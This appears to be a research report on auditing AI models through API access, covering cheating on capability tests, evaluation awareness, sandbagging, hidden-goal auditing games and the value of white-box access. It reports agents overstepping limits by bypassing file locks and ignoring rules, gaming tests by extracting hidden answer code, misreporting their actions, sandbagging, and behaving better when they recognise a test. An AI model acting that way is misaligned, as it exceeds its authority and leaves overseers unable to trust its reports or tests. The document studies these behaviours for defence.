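A model may handle billions of requests, so a failure that is unlikely to appear in any audit can still happen every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when sent that prompt once. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

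Suppose one prompt in 10 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% (10^−3), and one in 100 has at least 1% (10^−2). The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −3 to −2, as the number of prompts grows tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. For one prompt in 1,000 the exponent would be −1.33, a probability of about 5%, and for one in 10,000 it would be −0.89, or about 13%. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.

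They tested the method on Claude models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 predicted the highest probability to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires token probabilities. A smaller test used only repeated sampling, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In that test, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% three times out of four.

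Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that these forecasts assume the highest scores continue along the same straight line well beyond the tested range, and that the test prompts include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. They tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, an error that would give a developer false confidence. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

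*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines more efficient estimates for each prompt with a similar extrapolation. If a share *s* of prompts exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. This too assumes that the new prompts come from the same population as the old ones, which would fail if users adapted their prompts to get around safeguards.

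With 3,000 runs and no token probabilities, the auditor could make such a forecast only by running a few scenarios many times each. That design gives the weakest estimate of the overall rate. Thirty scenarios would also be too few. The smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used had 100 prompts, and the ten highest scores out of 30 would include many ordinary scenarios. The auditor would do better to run 3,000 different tasks once each and make no claim about rarer failures.

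## Testing capability and concealed behaviour through prompts

A faulty test can give the wrong result even with a well-chosen sample. A broken tool can make a capable model fail, and a scenario that looks artificial can make a model behave better than it would in ordinary use. An auditor with only an API account has to detect both problems from the outputs.

### Running a capability test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can repair faults in unfamiliar software without help.

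1. **Choose the tasks.** The auditor collects faults of varying difficulty, confirms that each has a solution, and records how long a skilled programmer takes to fix it. If the solution is on the public web, the task may only test the model's memory.
2. **Build the tools.** The auditor writes a scaffold, or harness, to execute the model's tool requests on a test computer.
3. **Set the budget.** The auditor limits the tokens, steps and attempts for each task. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts will usually fail if it has only one, but has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten.
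4. **Run and score.** Automated tests that the model cannot see check whether the repaired program works.
5. **Read the transcripts.** The auditor looks for broken tools in the failures and for cheating in the successes, then corrects the set-up and runs the affected tasks again.

Faults in the set-up can look like weaknesses in the model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an automated auditing tool of that name, reports that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 often misformatted tool requests when the researchers reached them through OpenRouter, which made the audits hard to interpret. In one run described in *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor wrote its tool requests as plain text, so no audit took place. The run still received the lowest possible misbehaviour score, as if the model under test had behaved perfectly.

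### Interpreting a low score

A low score can have at least six explanations, and the auditor's records help to separate them.

| Explanation | Typical sign in the records | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up | Malformed requests, timeouts, the same error many times | Ask a person to complete the task with the same tools |
| Weak elicitation | A sensible start, after which the model runs out of steps or overlooks a tool | Improve the instructions and tools, allow more attempts, and see whether the score keeps rising |
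| Refusal | The model declines, or does a milder version of the task | Set a harmless task that needs the same skill |
| Safety filter | A policy error, or an output that stops midway | Compare error messages and stop reasons, then set the harmless task |
| Sandbagging | Strange mistakes on easy steps | Compare results on harder tasks and under different framings |
| Inability | Sensible attempts that keep failing as the budget grows | None is conclusive, so report how much effort the test involved |

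If the model does well on the harmless task, it probably has the skill, and a refusal or filter explains the original failure. The auditor should not treat either as proof of safety, because determined users have often found ways around safeguards.

Filters can also distort comparisons between tests. Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as an AI auditor under three conditions. In one experiment, a filter blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk in two of the conditions but not in the third, where the auditor had a sample of real code to work from. The researchers left these audits out of their analysis. Counting the blocked runs as good behaviour would have created a difference between the conditions unrelated to the model under test.

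### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR had better access than customers get, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR still could not produce a figure it trusted.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon is not how long the model can run continuously. A model with a ten-hour horizon might take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

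To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write such a curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR detected cheating in a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's capability depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

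| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. Suppose an agent tries ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the auditor discards the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Solving the formula for *h* gives *h* = *t* × (*P*/(1 − *P*))^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, the three horizons are about 11, 32 and 64 hours. With *β* = 0.5, which makes the curve flatter, the lowest and highest horizons are about 7 and 256 hours.

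None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting it as success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software engineering. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

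Outside auditors can avoid part of this problem by deciding before the test how to score cheating and publishing the result under each scoring rule. They should also report how they looked for cheating, since METR could reclassify only the attempts it detected. An auditor who checked only whether the final program worked would have counted successful cheating as success and reported the highest figure.

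### Realistic scenarios and paired prompts

The cheating that spoiled METR's capability measurement is also evidence about behaviour, because using a strategy the task disallows is close to what the hypothetical developer means by exceeding authorised scope. But METR warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Tests of behaviour therefore need realistic situations and carefully controlled wording.

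One approach is to give the agent an ordinary job that includes an opportunity to misbehave. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in such scenarios. These cases show that a behaviour can occur but not how often, because the researchers chose high-stakes situations.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from ordinary coding sessions instead, and needed only API access. They took 100 real sessions from a public dataset and cut each one off partway through. An AI auditor then played the user and supplied the tool results while the model under test continued the work. The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations, and the researchers tested three models in every situation.

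| Situation | What counted as misbehaviour | Sessions with misbehaviour, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6, depending on the model |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files | 6 to 31 |
| The task requires editing a file that is read-only | Unlocking the file or getting round the lock | 87 to 94 |

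The violation rate varied far more between situations than between models, so a single rate for any of these models would depend mainly on the mix of situations tested.

The rates for the locked file may be less alarming than they look, because an agent might reasonably take the lock for a technical fault. Lim and Neo checked this with a paired test, in which two versions of a prompt differ in only one feature. They repeated the same 100 sessions with an explicit rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning and then wrote, "I need to work around it."

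This is good evidence that Kimi K3 sometimes ignores a clear prohibition. The difference between the models is somewhat less certain, because Lim and Neo reached Kimi K3 through OpenRouter without fixing which company served it. The two clean results also don't show that the other models never break the rule, because no violations in 100 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For the audit of 3,000 runs, the main lesson is to state the agent's permitted scope in every task. Otherwise the developer can reply that the agent misunderstood its instructions.

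When analysing paired prompts, the auditor can ignore pairs in which both versions gave the same result. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tasks with and without a sentence telling the agent that a supervisor will review its work. In eight tasks the agent breaks a rule only when the sentence is missing, and in one task only when it is present. If the sentence made no difference, each of these nine pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

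A control scenario can show what a model is reacting to. In Anthropic's tests with Petri, models acting as agents inside fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to the pattern of the story, not only to the harm.

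Consistency checks compare a model's statements with one another or with its actions. After each run, the auditor can ask the model whether it did anything outside its instructions and compare the answer with the tool log. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned. A model may answer falsely because it is confused rather than deceitful, but users still cannot rely on its account of what it did.

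### AI agents as auditors

Writing and running such scenarios by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly use AI agents to do it. In Petri, the best-known tool, a researcher writes a short "seed" instruction that describes a situation. An auditor model invents the details, plays the user and simulates the tools. The model under test, called the target, responds over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders can run it through most developers' APIs.

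Petri is better at finding examples of a behaviour than at measuring how often it occurs. Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on which seeds the researcher chose. Slater and colleagues found that they also depend on what material the auditor model is given. They studied reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. In another pairing, giving the auditor a sample codebase lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The target was the same in each comparison, so these differences came from changes in the audit.

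Transluce has built agents that search for prompts more systematically. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the agents learn by trial and reward to write realistic prompts, which Transluce uses to estimate a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. A lower bound can help refute a developer's claim that a behaviour is very rare, but it cannot confirm the claim. In related work, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models to generate prompts likely to produce a behaviour the researcher specifies.

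The best way to measure an AI auditor's detection rate is to test the auditor on models with known faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

- With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.
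- With transcripts from Petri as well, the figure fell to 30.9%, partly because the agent relied on them too heavily and asked fewer questions of its own.
- With the best black-box tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format, it rose to 58.0%. An auditor whose API accepts only chat messages could not use this tool.

These figures may overstate the agent's ability. It could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it was only 22.2% for the hardest type to audit. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger investigators might do better.

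Pooling the results of several agents can help. In an earlier test by Anthropic researchers, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so in 42%. Those agents could also inspect the model's internals and training data. The researchers had used the same test while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new model.

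Information about false alarms is harder to find. Lim and Neo had a person check samples of their AI judge's decisions. In the tests involving the colleague's login and the locked file, the person agreed with the judge in all 18 cases they could decide. In sessions where the user only asked questions, the person agreed in seven cases out of ten, which implies that about 55% of the judge's alarms were correct by the person's standard. The disagreements were all about edits to comments or documents. Lim and Neo argue that the judge was right, since their written rule covered any change to a file. Someone who cared only about changes to working code would still count those alarms as false.

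Human readers also make many errors. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI assistance detected 51% of sabotaged research projects and wrongly flagged 31% of honest ones. At those rates, if 1 project in 100 were sabotaged, about 98% of the projects they flagged would be honest.

An alarm from an AI agent is therefore a lead that a person needs to confirm from the tool log. Estimating how often the model misbehaves still requires a separate sample of tasks that no agent has steered towards misbehaviour.

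### Evaluation awareness

A confirmed rate may still be too low if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of evaluation awareness. The unprompted measure is how often a model mentions in its reasoning or output that it may be in a test. The prompted measure is how well the model can tell tests from real use when asked. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the unprompted measure as a lower bound on awareness and the prompted one as closer to an upper bound.

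Researchers showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more realistic. A model that could not tell the difference would pick the audit half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the audit in 2% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%. These models can therefore recognise Petri's scenarios almost perfectly when asked, although they may not think about it during an ordinary task.

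Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports evidence that it can. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages in other runs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the hypothetical agent's behaviour changed in the same proportion as in the removal experiment, a violation rate of 0.1% in tests would mean about 0.18% in real use, and the developer's claim would be false. The o3 experiment did not test anything like the agent's tasks, so this only illustrates how much the problem could matter.

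Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Ahlqvist and colleagues also think current models rarely appear to game evaluations, but expect realism in evaluations to become more important if that changes.

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot edit a model's reasoning, but can make the tests more realistic. Anthropic improved Petri's seed instructions and added a filter that sends implausible steps back for rewriting. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the target criticise several drafts of each step and choose the most realistic. This raised the share of pairs in which the audit looked more real from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, but the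 audits remained easy to recognise.

Audits seem more realistic when they start from a real session. When an AI judge compared Lim and Neo's audits, which start this way, with other real sessions, it rated the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43%, and Petri audits of the same situations without a real session scored 29%. But the 42% figure comes from only ten source sessions, and the models under test might have noticed more than the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Measuring eval awareness* also argues that this kind of comparison is fragile.

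The task itself can suggest to an agent that it is being tested, for example if someone suddenly gives it unusual authority and evidence of a crime. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that harmful scenarios and unnaturally structured conversations limited realism more than the wording of individual prompts did. This matters less for the 3,000 runs, because most of them can be ordinary office tasks.

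Making a test more realistic can also make the opportunity to misbehave easier to miss. Anthropic found that some models overlooked such opportunities once they were less obvious, and Lim and Neo found that in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's login details. If the model misses the opportunity, a run without violations is little evidence of its restraint. The auditor should record whether the agent encountered the opportunity in each run. If it did so in only 1,000 of 3,000 runs and committed no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3% per opportunity.

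An auditor can roughly estimate how much test awareness affects an agent's behaviour by running the same tasks with and without an obvious clue that they are tests, such as a folder called "test_cases". If the agent behaves better with the clue, its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and the rate of bad behaviour measured without the clue may also be too low. If the clue makes no difference, the agent may behave the same whether or not it detects a test, or it may have detected the test in both versions.

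### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose. Apollo Research lists such sandbagging among the deceptive behaviours researchers have observed in models since late 2024. These cases show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so outside studies designed to look for it.

An auditor can check for deliberate underperformance in three ways using only the model's outputs. On a 100-question test with four options per question, a model guessing at random should get about 25 right. Random guessing would produce a score of 15 or less only about 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the model could identify some of the correct answers and avoided them. The auditor can also check whether the model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind. Finally, the auditor can compare scores on the same tasks under different stated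 consequences, such as telling the model in one version that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use.

A model that sandbags carefully could defeat all three by answering at random or by failing only tasks above a certain difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models. A low score may therefore reflect sandbagging as well as weak elicitation. Sandbagging does not make high scores less reliable, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, though it may get a high score by cheating.

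### Relying on displayed reasoning

A model's reasoning text can help with many of these problems. Apollo Research calls it the main current evidence for evaluation awareness that a model puts into words, and says it can indicate that deception was deliberate. For example, Kimi K3's reasoning makes it hard to argue that the model missed the rule about read-only files. METR also sees a benefit in OpenAI not training models to make their reasoning look good, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

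But even complete reasoning text can omit important information. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model showed awareness of being tested in its reasoning text 0.8% of the time and in its internal activity 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research adds that safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning.

A summary of the model's reasoning may omit a passage about being in a test, and an outside auditor cannot check what is missing. The auditor can still use the summary to find leads. If it mentions a plan to get round a restriction, the auditor can look for the corresponding action in the tool log. A summary with nothing suspicious in it is very weak evidence of good behaviour. A low count of remarks about testing is also very weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested, because the count falls when the API hides the reasoning, even if the model is just as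 aware.

Auditors cannot rely only on the messages a model writes to its user. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra found that someone had deliberately locked a file. It removed the lock and described this as routine maintenance. A user who read only the messages would have thought the model was repairing the file.

The auditor counts violations in the 3,000 runs from the tool log, so hiding the agent's reasoning hardly affects the count. But without seeing the reasoning, the auditor often cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood its scope or ignored it, or whether it behaved well in the other runs because it suspected a test.

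## What deeper access would add

With access to a model's activations, auditors might be able to tell whether it had recognised a test, and with the developer's logs they could see how it behaves for customers. But developers have reasons to refuse such access, and in several recent experiments auditors with more access did little better than those with less.

### The argument against relying on queries

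Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit:

1. A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and typical test sets miss failures such as jailbreaks and backdoors.
2. Queries reach the whole system at once, so auditors cannot examine its parts separately.
3. The results depend on which queries the auditor chose. A developer that knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.
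4. Outputs do not reliably explain a decision. When language models justify their answers, the justification often differs from the process that produced the answer.
5. Finding a failure through queries does little to show how to fix it. The main remedy is to train the model on the failing examples, which may leave the cause in place.

White-box access would help with most of these problems. An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Fine-tuning lets the auditor check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of that training. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor choose what to test. For example, if the people who rated the model's answers during training came from a narrow social group, the auditor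 knows which biases to test for.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to show why access to activations is valuable. Queries can only provide examples of a model treating conservatives and liberals alike. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. However, an auditor can only try particular classifiers, and a better one might succeed. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly.

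The argument for deeper access is stronger for claims about a model's worst behaviour than for claims about how often a behaviour occurs, which a random sample can estimate well. Auditors with only an API can also use some white-box methods indirectly. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, whose weights anyone can download, and then sent the same prompts to the closed models.

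### Developers' objections

Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal data, or let someone steal the model. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, rated these risks for each type of access after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. They considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type, because an intruder could insert a backdoor or remove safety controls. They said that reading the weights carried a high risk of theft, and that seeing the training data carried a high risk of revealing how to build a similar model. They call the ratings indicative.

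Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This leak is a good reason not to send auditors a copy of a model's weights, but a weaker reason to refuse them supervised access on the developer's own servers, where they would never hold a copy.

Ordinary API accounts carry risks too. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate querying as a medium risk for theft and a high risk for jailbreaks, yet developers accept both risks from paying customers. Casper and colleagues say that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because developers regularly recruit from one another. But they also say that, without outside legal rules, developers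 may find it harder to enforce security measures on visiting auditors than on employees.

Some developers have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Later experiments suggest that whether it is true depends on what the auditor wants to know.

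### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that receives information about a model and gives a verdict. They trained probes on examples with known answers, then tested them on new ones. To vary access, they first showed the probe only the model's output, then added probabilities or similar scores, and then hidden layers, the successive stages of the model's internal processing. They used the number of parameters in the probe to represent computing power.

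| Question for the probe | Models under audit | Queries | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are a classifier's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Average error of the estimate |
| Did the developer report the model's answer to this query, or its answer to a different one? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUROC |
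| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates two groups, here lies and honest replies. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

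A lie detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if lies are as rare as scope violations.

Deeper access did little to improve estimates of a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If those averages are 0.60 and 0.45, the gap is 0.15. More queries cut the average error in estimating the gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. Both averages are taken over the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate the gap without internal access. An agent's violation rate is also an average over outputs, and internal access would probably improve that estimate just as little.

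**Manipulated responses.** The researchers imitated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They chose the closest input for which the model gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A probe that saw only predictions did no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over all the query and computing budgets, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it retains information about the input that later layers discard.

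The same trick would be harder to hide in a language model's replies, because a paragraph that answers the wrong question usually looks out of place. But an auditor would have the same problem as the probe if the developer ran the tests and reported only a pass or fail for each one.

In the lie-detection test, language models judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer where it otherwise gave the right one. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it reached an average AUROC of 0.90. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised this to 0.98, and with that layer the probe reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts. Each further layer added at most 0.01. With 3,000 transcripts, making the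 probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The benefit of full access depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator that set its access requirements after testing only Gemma could set them too low for Mistral.

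The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new situation, where a model under pressure to avoid harm chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing. Using more transcripts usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and using more layers sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. A frontier model that deceived an auditor would be unlikely to have such an instruction, so the 0.98 is a poor guide to how well a real audit would detect deception.

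The classifiers in the other two experiments had only five input features each, and their hidden layers are a very rough stand-in for a frontier model's. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, but a real auditor would not know which run was best. A better-designed probe, however, might achieve more with the same access. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the general conclusion that the value of access depends on the question than to any particular estimate of how many queries access to hidden layers can replace.

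### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it, so researchers can check the auditors' conclusions against the truth. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team with only an API did not. This favours deeper access, but the evidence is a single failure by one team, and the comparison doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

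*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game, run by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, that gave a less encouraging result. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

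A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest but less capable model. One of the honest models was a small model with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and took its poor results as a sign of sandbagging.

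Activations did contain useful evidence. The team trained probes to tell honest from deceptive activations, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But double negatives also produced high scores, and the team did not trust the probes enough to change its verdict.

For another 80 hours, the blue team could also train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test and checked whether its score on the rest of the test jumped. This revealed that Cedar was sandbagging, and the team also cleared one of the honest models. The team had no time to try the method on the hacking exercises where Oak was sandbagging. It became less suspicious of Oak and finished with two correct out of five. Later analysis found that the method would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised an honest model's score on a difficult science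 test by 10 points, so a jump does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

The blue team had access to the models' activations throughout and still failed, so access to a model's internals is not enough by itself. Training the models helped the team most, and a developer can allow that through an API without revealing the weights. Taylor and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the numbers, since they studied ten models (including five from an easier trial game) and one blue team. Retraining might work less well on a model that chooses to sandbag than on one with a planted trigger.

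Sheshadri and colleagues later tested more models, using AI agents to audit 56 with planted behaviours. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, raising the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, success stayed at about 34%. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The best black-box tool outperformed every white-box tool.

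Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found that the value of white-box tools depended on the bias. All three tools helped an agent find racial bias, but altering activations made the agent worse at finding age bias.

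All these games use deliberately planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the results can vary greatly with the training method, and that nobody knows whether a tool that works on planted behaviours would also work on ones that arise naturally. The games are better evidence about which tools fail than about how well any tool would work on a frontier model.

### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

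Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives auditors a more specific reason to want activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume that a model always recognises a black-box test and that this affects the results. The model may not mention this recognition in its reasoning. In one analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The translations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never stated it.

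Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator suppress the pattern of activations associated with being in a test. Anthropic suppressed this pattern in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should generally have whatever access a developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators do not need it.

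The proposal for equal access is the most persuasive part of this case. If a developer had to suppress evaluation awareness to trust its own results, it can hardly expect outsiders to reach reliable conclusions without doing the same. The evidence comes from a few models and scenarios, which is too little to support the assumption that awareness always distorts results. Suppressing a pattern of activations can also disturb the model in other ways, so the evaluator should make random changes of the same size for comparison. If the random changes increase misbehaviour as much, reduced evaluation awareness does not explain the increase.

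Apollo Research says that training is less likely to hide evidence in activations than in outputs. This may be true, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which training made models evade detectors that read activations, and the red team in their own auditing game was not allowed to try this. As an evaluator, Apollo Research also benefits professionally from deeper access, though this does not make its argument wrong.

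### Testing without safeguards

A developer can switch off the filters for an auditor. It can also provide a version of the model without the usual refusals, often called "helpful-only". According to Hurel and colleagues, developers commit under the EU's Code of Practice to giving outside evaluators such versions where appropriate.

Switching off the filters would be particularly helpful in the audit of 3,000 runs. Suppose the auditor finds two violations and a filter stops another 20 runs partway. If none of those 20 would have become violations, the rate is about 0.07%, and the developer's claim of under 0.1% looks plausible. If all 20 would have, the rate is 0.73% and the claim is false. With the filters off, the runs would continue and the auditor could count the violations.

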